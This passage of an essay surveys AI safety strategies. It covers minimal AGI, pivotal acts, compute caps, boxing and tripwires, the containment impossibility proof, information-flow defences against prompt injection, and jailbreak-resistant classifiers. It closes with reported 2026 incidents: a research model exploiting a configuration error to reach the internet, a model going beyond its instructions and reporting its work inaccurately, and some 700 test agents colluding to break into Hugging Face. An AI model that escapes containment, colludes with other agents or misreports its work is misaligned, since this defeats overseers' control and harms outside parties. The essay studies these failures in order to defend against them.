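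How developers combine safeguards also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, less than the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but someone who needs an answer can't tell which model to believe. Safeguards avoid this problem because developers can halt the system whenever any one of them raises an alarm, though this also causes more false alarms. If three independent safeguards each stop 5% of harmless actions, together they stop about 14%.

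All these experiments measure accidental errors. An attacker or a misaligned AI could look for the cases that every safeguard misses, which would make the overlap matter more than one would expect from the averages.

### Which alignment techniques fail together

Dung and Mai ask how far alignment techniques share the conditions under which they might fail. They consider seven techniques and seven conditions:

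- developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety
- capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps
- models become deceptive early in training
- AI systems collude with one another
- something sets off emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave much more widely
- judging work is not much easier than doing it
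- models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways

The cheap techniques share the most weaknesses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, its variant in which an AI gives the feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, are all affordable, but Dung and Mai judge them vulnerable to every other condition on the list. The one exception is that reinforcement learning from human feedback gives AI systems no opportunity to collude. Combining the three would therefore add less protection than their number suggests.

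Techniques with greater practical drawbacks are vulnerable to fewer problems. Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, avoids early deception, emergent misalignment and dangerous generalisation. However, it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so developers have a strong incentive not to use it. Iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, also has significant practical drawbacks, and it remains vulnerable to deception, collusion and dangerous generalisation.

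Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Debate could expose a deceptive model that had fooled representation engineering. Representation engineering, unlike debate, doesn't depend on the AIs not colluding or on a task being easier to judge than to do. But both methods depend on the model generalising well from its training.

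They call this analysis exploratory, and it can't supply the probabilities needed for the calculation with three safeguards. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to deception but fail on different deceptive models. The analysis is more useful for deciding where to look for a common blind spot than for estimating its size.

### Scaling without failing gracefully, and the reverse

A method can fail gracefully without scaling. Dung and Mai mention the policy of building only AI at the level of 2010. Such systems can't cause a catastrophe, so small faults in them or in their safeguards do little harm. But the policy doesn't scale, because more capable systems are so useful that many developers would build them anyway.

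Some designs for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, do not fail gracefully. A commenter on Garrabrant's post says that his own oracle designs are robust to scale if the assumptions about the box around them hold, but fail if those assumptions are wrong. He sees some benefit in this, because people then know where the problems might lie. But the designs give no protection once the box leaks, and a more capable oracle could do more harm through a small leak.

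## Building only the capabilities that a dangerous period requires

If a developer keeps its own AI at the level of 2010, that doesn't protect anyone from stronger AI built by other developers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI proposed making the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) just powerful enough to end this danger. AGI means AI that can learn and reason across about as many subjects as people can.

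MIRI (2017) explained the strategy in a fundraising appeal by reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. People can't yet say with much confidence what such a future would look like, so they need a stable period to work it out without haste. That can't begin until the end of the acute risk period, when someone could cause a global catastrophe by building or deploying advanced AI. Ending the acute risk period would take some new technology, which MIRI didn't name. MIRI thought the most likely way to get it soon enough was for a careful project to have an AGI carry out a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks. It therefore hoped for a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities those tasks require.

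Rob Bensinger's *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* mentions at least two readers who misread the phrase as "minimally aligned AGI", or who thought MIRI was recommending weak systems as a substitute for careful work. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and also keep its capabilities to a minimum. Even a system designed to be weak needs careful safety work, since it may turn out smarter than anyone intended.

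### The least dangerous thinking

Arbital's *Minimality principle* gives the general rule behind the strategy, which is that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that will stop the AGIs built soon after it from destroying the world. A plan's danger here depends on how dangerous the AI's thinking has to be, which can differ from how risky its physical actions look. The principle would favour blasting a tunnel through a mountain, if that needed only routine engineering, over a plan consisting entirely of polite conversation that needed an AI very good at manipulating people.

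The same rule applies to the strategies an AI considers within a task. An AI that considers only metallurgy when looking for a stronger alloy may miss a good idea, but it won't think of breaking into a rival's laboratory, as it might if it considered strategies from every field. Some tasks may need the wider search, so Arbital recommends making such searches rare and visible to the programmers. People would have to approve each one beforehand and check its results before the AI continued.

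A minimal AGI would be task-directed. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines this as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort. Bostrom calls the alternative a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own initiative and would presumably make itself as capable as it could. A task-directed system can stop to ask what its users meant. It may also be easier to describe one job properly, such as curing cancer without harming the patients, than to describe everything people value. The main disadvantage is moral hazard, because the people who give the orders are tempted to abuse their power for as long as they use the AI.

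Christiano, commenting on Arbital, doubted that waiting for orders makes an AI much safer. A system that needs a person for every medium-term decision soon becomes impractical, and the problem gets worse if that person needs advice from other AIs that are also waiting for orders. He preferred a system that predicts what its users would tell it to do. He argued that its mistakes would mostly be harmless, because even a mediocre predictor would predict that users don't give orders that get them killed. Yudkowsky replied that a system searching for plans that people would approve may find one that they would approve by mistake and that would kill them. They didn't settle the point in that exchange, but Christiano's worry about speed matters for any project that has to stay ahead of less careful ones.

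Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI*, sums up how to limit such a system as "don't run the search". A developer who fears that an AI will find a way out of its computer can build it so that it never looks for one, or can let it look and rely on containment to stop it. If containment fails, a system that has been looking for a way out is ready to escape. A reader of Bensinger's post asked about an intermediate approach, in which developers know that a flaw will appear at some level of capability and keep the system well below it. The reply was that developers who rely heavily on this approach with their first AGI are probably "in a really bad state". Developers want a system that tries no harder than it must and fails safely if it tries much harder than they expected.

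Developers can choose between these designs only if they know what their system is searching for. MIRI wanted them to be able to say what problem each part of the system was working on, much as security engineers can explain why a program has no unforeseen weaknesses. Nobody can do this for today's large models, so for now developers mostly have to rely on barriers around the models.

The case for building a minimal system rests on four claims:

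- every capability that developers add creates more ways to fail
- some task would be enough to end the acute risk period
- that task requires much less than general capability
- developers can stop once they have a system that can do it

### Whether fewer capabilities mean fewer failures

Bensinger argues that each capability a developer has to align brings extra difficulty and more points of failure. Suppose that developers have a 98% chance of aligning any one capability, and that success with one has no bearing on the others. The chance that they succeed with all $n$ of them is

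$$0.98^n.$$

This is 82% for 10 capabilities and 36% for 50, so leaving out 40 unnecessary ones would more than double the chance of success.

The successes may well not be independent. If developers align every capability with a single training method that works for all of them or for none, the chance that all are aligned is 98% however many there are, so leaving some out doesn't raise it.

But two capabilities can also be safe separately and dangerous together, as knowledge of toxic chemicals and skill at ordering supplies online might be. Ten capabilities form 45 pairs, while 50 form 1,225. If each pair has a one in a thousand chance of being dangerous, the chance that nothing goes wrong falls to 78% for 10 capabilities and 11% for 50. This assumption makes the case for minimality much stronger than the simple calculation does.

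Both calculations assume that developers can add or leave out capabilities one at a time. Yudkowsky warns that separating capabilities is harder than it looks, because an AGI doesn't have separate hand-made modules for thinking about cars and planes that its makers could set to different levels. He has since compared the problem to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Greater capability is also useful for almost any goal, so the system may have an incentive to acquire the capabilities its developers left out.

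A developer who wants 10 capabilities may therefore have to train a general system with all 50 and then restrict the other 40. Each restriction can also fail, so the argument from points of failure supports removing capabilities, or never creating them, much more than it supports suppressing them.

Leaving out a capability can also make a system less safe. Christiano didn't see how an AI could carry out instructions properly without being good at predicting the person who gave them. An AI that knows a lot about chemistry but very little about people might follow an order in a way nobody wanted, which would be a failure of robustness to scaling down. Yudkowsky thought a cautious system might get by with less understanding. It could avoid all unnecessary side effects, including harmless ones, and report any large effects it expected so that people could check them. He thought this would be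 hard, but plausibly much easier than teaching the system everything people count as harm.

### Whether a limited system could end the danger

A pivotal act is a single action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example is to have an AI use microscopic machines to destroy every GPU, the type of chip used for training large models. He doesn't recommend doing this, and he expects every real candidate to be politically unacceptable. He chose the example as a slight overestimate of how powerful an AI would have to be to carry out a pivotal act.

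Yudkowsky has also come to believe that no weak system could perform such an act. If the task required no more than human ability, he argues, people could do it now. They can't, because the developers they would have to stop don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as they are. The AI would therefore have to do things that people couldn't have worked out for themselves, and an AI that can do that is no longer weak enough to be safe. He compares such a system to a nuclear core, which can go supercritical and melt down unless people keep its safety features working. He grants that a weak AI can be perfectly safe, but argues that it wouldn't stop some other company from destroying the world six months later.

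If he is right, any AI that can end the acute risk period is powerful enough to be dangerous. MIRI's proposal still holds, because such a system might be extremely dangerous and still be less so than one with every capability its makers could give it. But a "minimal" system is then much less reassuring, and nearly all the safety has to come from alignment.

Yudkowsky, though, infers too quickly that what people can't do now requires superhuman thinking. Nobody can currently stop every dangerous AI project, but the obstacle may be a lack of agreement or reliable inspections rather than a lack of intelligence. Carlsmith expects political will to change as AI transforms people's lives and evidence of danger builds up, and he thinks AI labour could make new ways of restraining development practical. But he notes that restraint depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions,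 so AI labour may speed it up less than it would speed up technical research.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, objects to relying on a single act. He writes that if humanity needs to change course, many people and institutions could bring this about through separate acts. That takes more coordination, but it may be more practical and require less extreme risks. In an earlier post he had argued that even intending to carry out a pivotal act has bad consequences. A company that plans to disable everyone else's AI gives its rivals, and their governments, a reason to hurry or to strike first. It also can't easily prove that it would give up its power afterwards. The moral hazard of an obedient AI is also greatest when the AI is ordered to overpower everyone else.

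A commenter on Critch's post described the remaining dispute in terms of the Overton window, the range of policies that are politically acceptable at a given time. Critch believes that people can reach safety using only means within it. Yudkowsky denied that Critch's example, an "AI immune system", was such a means, and the commenter wondered whether either could currently name one.

What is acceptable can change within a few years. In 2017, MIRI hoped that a careful project would build an AGI and use it to end the danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who are on MIRI's technical governance team, now want the world to halt before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, mentions that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit the development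 of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

### Holding back together

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses the term "capability restraint" for deliberate limits on how far or how fast developers advance AI. A developer acting alone can "burn a lead" if it is ahead, slowing down to work on safety until the others have nearly caught up. If it has no lead, it can drop out of the race, but then it has no control over what the remaining developers build.

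A lead may not provide much time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore propose a global agreement.

Carlsmith uses an example to show that a country can do better by holding back if its rival does too, contrary to the common assumption that racing is always better and such agreements are therefore hopeless. In the example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and eventually 10% if neither rushes. If your rival is rushing, you have reason to rush too, since your winning means a lower risk and a world you like better. But if your rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10%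 to 50%.

How much would you have to dislike a world led by your rival for rushing to be worth that? Let a world led by you be worth 1, extinction 0, and a world led by your rival $v$, and suppose that if both countries hold back, the outcome lies halfway between the two worlds. Holding back is then better than rushing if

$$0.9\times\frac{1+v}{2}>0.5,$$

that is, if $v$ is greater than one ninth. A country could value its rival's victory at only an eighth of its own and still prefer to wait, as long as it believed that the rival was waiting too. Below one ninth, it would rush whatever the rival did.

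Real governments may not accept these probabilities, and Carlsmith notes that a government that doesn't believe in the risk will rush regardless. But the example shows that expecting the other side to cheat can cause the race everyone fears.

Delaying superintelligence might mean losing people whom a safe version would have saved. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year. Even if superintelligence would eliminate both, he calculates, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for at least a few years, though maybe not for decades.

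The timing of a pause matters for the same reason. Early in a pause, researchers can make the easiest safety improvements, so the risk from misaligned AI may fall quickly. But if AI is also making biological weapons easier to build, each year of waiting becomes more dangerous. Carlsmith regards this as an argument for pausing earlier. He also prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability to one long pause after which the race resumes.

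#### Caps on computing power

A limit on AI development has to apply to something inspectors can measure. In *Close the Gates*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024) proposes a hard limit on the computing power that goes into one model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or steps of arithmetic. By his account, training GPT-4 took around $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP. Chips are much easier to control than software, because they are expensive and only a few companies can make the advanced ones.

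In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre suggests a cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP on the total computation behind any model's output, and another of $10^{20}$ FLOP per second on the speed at which a model runs. Chips could help enforce these limits. For example, a chip could connect only to chips on an approved list, or stop working when its licence ran out.

These caps are meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and they allow systems far more powerful than a minimal one. Aguirre earlier estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person. His speed limit is at least 10,000 times higher. He accepts that such caps probably wouldn't prevent an AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption.

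For systems below the caps, he relies on legal liability. He thinks the most acute risks come from AI that is highly autonomous, very general and very capable. Developers of such systems would be liable for the harm they cause even without negligence, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. Systems that lack one of the three properties would get more lenient treatment. Examples include a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, a modest personal assistant, which is autonomous and general but not very capable, and a brilliant system that can't act independently.

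This is a looser form of minimality, since developers would leave out only one property and could choose which. Carlsmith suspects that it would sacrifice more useful capability than Aguirre hopes. Yudkowsky's concern about the difficulty of separating capabilities also applies, because a highly capable and general model that only answers questions may need little more than a program around it to start acting on its own.

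Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and requiring approval and monitoring for those above $10^{22}$. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much computing power as they would allow. They chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computing power it takes to produce a dangerous model, and because setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

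A fixed cap also gets weaker as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves each year, then after ten years a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP could produce what takes about $10^{27}$ today, so the strict limit would permit what Aguirre's looser one permits now. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit some research on algorithms, although such a ban is much harder to verify than a limit on the use of large numbers of chips. Aguirre expects that governments may have to lower the caps over time, and that computing power might eventually stop being a useful measure of danger.

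By Christiano's standard, compute caps don't scale. They fail gracefully if violations are small, because a model trained with 10% more computing power than the law allows will be only slightly more capable than a legal one. But if the whole agreement collapsed, developers might use years of accumulated chips and ideas to make a large jump in capability before society had adapted. Carlsmith lists such "overhangs" among the ways that restraint can do harm, and worries even more that enforcing restraint worldwide would concentrate power.

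### Whether developers stop

A commenter on Bensinger's post suspected that nobody could build a minimal AGI, because intelligence might resemble arithmetic. Anyone who understands addition well enough to build a useful adding machine can build one that adds perfectly, the commenter argued, so there is no such thing as a minimal adder. Large language models, however, have improved gradually as developers used more computing power, so there are intermediate points at which to stop. Stopping at a chosen set of capabilities is harder because, as Aguirre notes, nobody can predict exactly which new ones a larger training run will produce.

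Developers also have to want to stop. Events in 2026 give some evidence about whether they do, though none of the companies involved was trying to build a minimal system. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It could still use up a lead by pausing, but it gave up the option of leaving the race.

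Other developments pointed towards restraint. In August OpenAI restarted a large training run it had paused, but still held back some smaller ones. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to pace their work. After test versions of their models had got into other organisations' systems, both companies said pacing would make sense, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

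OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. Eleven days is very short compared with the years Carlsmith has in mind, but OpenAI's security work found serious problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had AI agents attack its own research systems, and they found ways to get some internet access through almost every service that still had an outside connection. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, later reported several more vulnerabilities.

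OpenAI also cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Release After Safety Concerns* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that tests had shown the model could go beyond its instructions and report its work inaccurately. This is the best evidence from 2026 that a leading company will give up a product for safety, even when it has strong competitors. It is also evidence that such restraint can be brief, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

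OpenAI's competitors kept advancing after it released GPT-6 Astra in September. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had since overtaken that model on some programming tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it on a general index of capability. On that index, GPT-6 Astra scored about 57, Carbon 60, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Fable 5.2 65. If OpenAI had released nothing better than GPT-6 Astra, within three months it would have been about three points behind Google and eight behind Anthropic.

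Bloomberg quotes OpenAI as saying that the delay came about because GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". The company wanted a better-behaved model, and the one it released was also more capable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends it for "your hardest projects", and customers pay for that breadth, whereas a minimal system would do a few chosen tasks and little else. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. If so, OpenAI is selling one of the capabilities that it would be most important to leave out of a minimal system.

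None of this refutes MIRI's claim that a suitable project could stop. MIRI required a project to have strong security, trustworthy leadership and a large enough lead to spend a long time on safety, and in 2017 it believed that no project met all its conditions. Bensinger explained that trustworthy leadership meant, among other things, that non-technical managers couldn't interfere if the technical leaders needed to abort the project or delete its code. The companies of 2026 had small leads, investors to satisfy and products to sell. Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut when GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

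Companies in this position can evidently pause to fix a fault, but they have given little sign that they would stop because their models were already capable enough. When OpenAI resumed training, it kept building general capability. It also cut its models off from the internet, which restricts their access without limiting what they can learn to do.

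## Limiting what a system can reach

A developer can limit an AI system's reach, as OpenAI did by cutting off its models' internet access, without knowing the system's goals or finding its dangerous knowledge. But this works only if the system can't get past the barrier, and a barrier that contains one system may not contain a more capable one.

### Boxes, incentives and tripwires

Danaher's IEET summary divides Bostrom's boxing into physical and informational containment. A physical box is a sealed place without robot arms or other devices that the AI could use to break out. The AI might still signal to other machines by moving electrons in its processor to make radio waves, so the builders may need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks those waves. Bostrom thinks boxes could have other weak points that nobody has noticed, and that people may come to trust boxes too much.

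Informational containment limits the messages that pass in and out. At the extreme, the AI reads typed questions and answers only yes or no. An AI with more freedom to talk might trick the people who read its answers into letting it out. Informational containment therefore assumes that the AI can't persuade them to do so with the messages they allow. Both kinds of containment also make the AI less useful, which its sponsors may not accept.

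Incentive methods leave the AI able to misbehave but try to make misbehaving worse for it than cooperating. One scheme uses cryptographic tokens, which are strings of numbers that the developers create before the AI and store securely. The developers destroy the tokens if the AI tries to seize them. Each token gives the AI 99% of the utility it has yet to gain, where utility measures how far the AI gets what it wants. Bostrom supposes that the AI has less than a 1% risk of losing the next token if it cooperates, and at least a 2% risk if it defects.

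Suppose that cooperating carries a 1% risk for every token. The AI can then expect 99% of the utility still available. If it defects, at a 2% risk to the next token, and somehow makes sure of all the later ones, it can expect

$$0.98\times 0.99+0.01=0.9802,$$

or about 98%. It therefore does better to cooperate. Long-term plots are worth very little to it, because all the tokens after the next one add up to only 1% of the total.

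But the margin is small, and it exists only while defecting is the riskier choice. If the AI finds a way to defect at a 1% risk, defecting is worth up to $0.99\times 0.99+0.01=0.9901$, slightly more than cooperating. The scheme assumes that the AI can't get away with defection, so it offers no protection against a treacherous turn. Bostrom also suggests that the AI might worry that its overseers will lose power or make a mistake, and take dangerous precautions to protect its supply of tokens. He adds that the overseers might be unable to tell whether the results they pay for are good.

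Society could supply the incentives instead. *Superintelligence 13* mentions the economist Robin Hanson's view that people trust their neighbours because they share institutions that keep the peace, not because they are sure of each other's values. Hanson thinks bringing AIs into those institutions matters more than giving them the right values. This works as long as no AI, or alliance of AIs, is strong enough to ignore the institutions.

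Bostrom's tripwires come in three kinds. Behavioural tripwires detect signs of an attempt to break out, such as an unexpected radio signal. Ability tripwires regularly test the AI and shut the project down if it shows a new skill or improves too fast. Content tripwires monitor its internal processing for suspicious changes, for example in how it represents its goals. Developers can also set up a "honey pot", a tempting opportunity that only a badly motivated AI would take. All of these depend on the AI not recognising the test, and on people being able to stop it after the alarm sounds. Developers may also weaken the tripwires if repeated shutdowns make them impatient.

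### What the containment proof rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021) that perfect containment is mathematically impossible. They build on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever.

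The proof starts by supposing that somebody has written a perfect harm checker. Given any program and its input, the checker always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people. Now take any program $T$ with input $I$, and write a new program that does two things in order:

1. It runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, where $T$ can't affect anything.
2. When $T$ finishes, it carries out some action that harms people.

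The new program is harmful if $T$ finishes and harmless if $T$ runs forever. A perfect harm checker could therefore determine whether any program $T$ finishes on any input $I$. Turing proved that no program can do this, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program and takes in data as complex as the state of the world. They call it containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need a perfect checker for harm.

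The second half of that definition is very demanding. A sealed box with no outputs would prevent every harmful action, but it doesn't count as containment under this definition because it also prevents harmless ones. The theorem doesn't rule out a cautious checker that blocks whatever it can't show to be safe, though such a checker will block some harmless actions, as any practical safeguard does.

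The proof also concerns arbitrary programs, and developers can choose which programs to build. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the impossibility result but point out that developers can combine components with a proven property in ways that preserve it. An ordinary neural network, for instance, does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always finishes. Testing it on every possible input is then possible in principle but infeasible in practice, because an input of 300 bits, or about 40 letters, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

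A filter takes far less work. Melo and colleagues describe a judge, a program that approves or rejects each output. If it rejects one, the system returns a harmless output that the judge has already approved. Everything that leaves the system therefore has the judge's approval, whatever happens inside the network. They give the modest example of a network that should report its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. A final step can force any other number into that range, so nobody has to prove anything about the network.

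The guarantee gets weaker when a program calls the model repeatedly, as it must for an agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions). Each step may pass the judge while the steps together do something the judge never checked. The loop may also run forever and never produce a final result to judge. Limiting the number of steps solves the second problem but not the first, and somebody still has to specify what the judge should accept.

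Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the appeal to restricted programs. They reply that formal verification, which proves that software has some property, works only for very limited programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think a superintelligence meant for problems like epidemics and climate change could not be so limited. This is a claim about usefulness and not part of the theorem. They also overlook the difference between restricting a program and restricting what it can reach. Suppose a bank's software refuses any transfer that would take an AI's spending above £100 a day. The AI can be as complicated as you like, because the software only has to add up the transfers.

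The bank's rule is about money, but an AI could do harm with £50 or with a letter. The theorem shows that software can't apply the rule "do no harm" perfectly to every program. Developers therefore have to choose a rule that is simpler to check, and accept that some harmful actions will satisfy it.

### Rules for tools and data

Most current agents are language models with tools. To send an email, for example, the model must write a request to use the email tool, and an ordinary program around the model either carries out or blocks that request. This makes the program a natural place for a barrier.

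The simplest barrier is a list of permissions. In one popular code editor, for example, GitHub's Copilot assistant can read files on its own but asks the user before doing most other things. But people who see many such requests tend to approve them without thinking.

Permissions also do little to prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward private mail to a stranger. The agent needs permission to read and send email for the user's task, and the same permissions allow it to follow the attacker's instruction.

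Information-flow control uses labels to distinguish instructions by where they came from. It labels the user's request "trusted" and an email from outside "untrusted". Another label on each item lists the people who may read it.

The labels then follow the data. Anything the model writes after reading both trusted and untrusted text is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two.

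Finally, a program outside the model checks the labels against a rule before each use of a tool. One rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it is based entirely on trusted data. Another allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. The program doesn't interpret the text, so the wording can't affect the result of the check.

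Applied crudely, these rules would stop the agent from doing its job, because everything it did after reading the emails would be untrusted, including sending the summary. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called FIDES to deal with this. It puts untrusted text into a closed container and shows the main model only the container's name. The main model can pass the container to a tool, or to a second model that has no tools. The second model can write the summary, which goes into another container, and the main model can have it sent without reading it.

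Sometimes the main model's next step depends on what the emails contain. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting that the emails propose, the second model can report whether there is one, but only by answering "yes" or "no". An attacker may still be able to make it give the wrong answer, but can't use that answer to pass a new instruction to the main model.

FIDES guarantees only that secrets can't flow directly to people who aren't allowed to read them. An observer may still infer something about a secret from which tools the agent uses, their order, or how long the agent takes. A stricter guarantee would forbid the agent from doing almost anything publicly visible after reading a secret. The rules also don't ensure that the work is good. A malicious email could tell the second model to write an empty summary, and FIDES would send it.

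FIDES pays for this protection in completed tasks. On AgentDojo, a set of 97 everyday office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. When Costa and colleagues turned off the rules but kept the containers, 21 got through. With no attackers present, the same underlying model completed these shares of the tasks:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | FIDES with rules |
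|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 53% |
| Messaging | 93% | 48% |

Some of the loss is unavoidable, because some banking tasks involve reading a file and doing what it says, which the rules forbid. The rest comes from mistakes the model makes with the containers, and this part shrinks as models improve. With a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

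*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reduces this burden further by extending FIDES into an agent called PRUDENTIA. The agent takes the rules into account when planning, and it must give a reason before it opens a container. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of each job separately.

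With one model, PRUDENTIA completed 59% of the AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone for approval, compared with 50% for FIDES. With another model, when people could approve actions that broke the rules, PRUDENTIA completed 73% with about 19 approvals in total, while FIDES completed 76% with about 37. Both systems blocked every attack, but Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person would spot and refuse a malicious request. Fewer approvals make that assumption more plausible, because people check requests less carefully when they are tired.

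Strict rules on information flow may hamper agents more as their tasks get longer. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents that pass information to one another and remember what they receive. Restrictive labels spread from one piece of data to everything it touches, a problem known as label creep. In layouts where agents had to relay messages through others, the number of tool uses that avoidably ended up under a restrictive label grew as tasks went from 4 tool uses to 20.

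Connecting agents directly helped, but the number of connections to monitor can then grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design can't prevent label creep, and that developers also need ways to relax labels safely. The simulation used no language models, so its results suggest a direction but aren't a forecast. If the results are right, strict information-flow rules scale like Christiano's imitating car. The rules stay safe, but people are increasingly tempted to switch to something less restrictive.

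### Classifiers

A label showing where a text came from does not help when a trusted user asks for instructions to make a weapon. To catch such cases, developers screen inputs and outputs with classifiers, which can only estimate whether a text is dangerous.

Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers" raised the cost of running its models by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. They also made the models refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. Outsiders whom Anthropic invited to break the system found one universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many different forbidden questions.

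*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the replacement. A classifier that needs very little compute monitors every conversation as the model writes, and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier that needs more. Both classifiers judge each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This takes a fortieth of the compute needed to run a large classifier on everything, and it refuses 0.05% of real users' queries. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found no universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight target questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

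That is a good result with little downside, but it reflects only what those testers managed to do. Howe and colleagues found that attacks on language models succeed more often as attackers use more computing power, and someone may use more than the testers did. Prompt injection defences that are also probabilistic have a poor record. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attacks got past a combination of two such defences every time, and past 12 others about as easily.

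Classifiers can fail gradually or abruptly. If a classifier misses one dangerous request in a thousand at random, an attacker gets an occasional answer, and the developer can ban people who repeatedly trigger it. A universal jailbreak is much worse, because a single method gets past the classifier on every question, and whoever finds it can publish it.

### Different safeguards for different users

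No single classifier setting suits every user, because a security researcher needs the same knowledge of software flaws that a criminal wants. In 2026 the leading companies responded by giving some users more access than others. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

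Tiered access keeps most people from using a capability but leaves it in the model. This reduces the number of people who might misuse the capability and lets the developer check who they are. But a dishonest approved user, or someone who steals an approved user's password, gets the full capability. If the model is more capable, such a failure is more harmful but no less likely.

These arrangements also cover only customers' use of a model. They don't restrain the model while its developer is testing it, which is when the best-known containment failures of 2026 began.

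### The containment failures of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from the outside world and from one another. Gregory and colleagues cite the incident as evidence of the harm agents can do, and note that the agents communicated through shared channels. The evaluator METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

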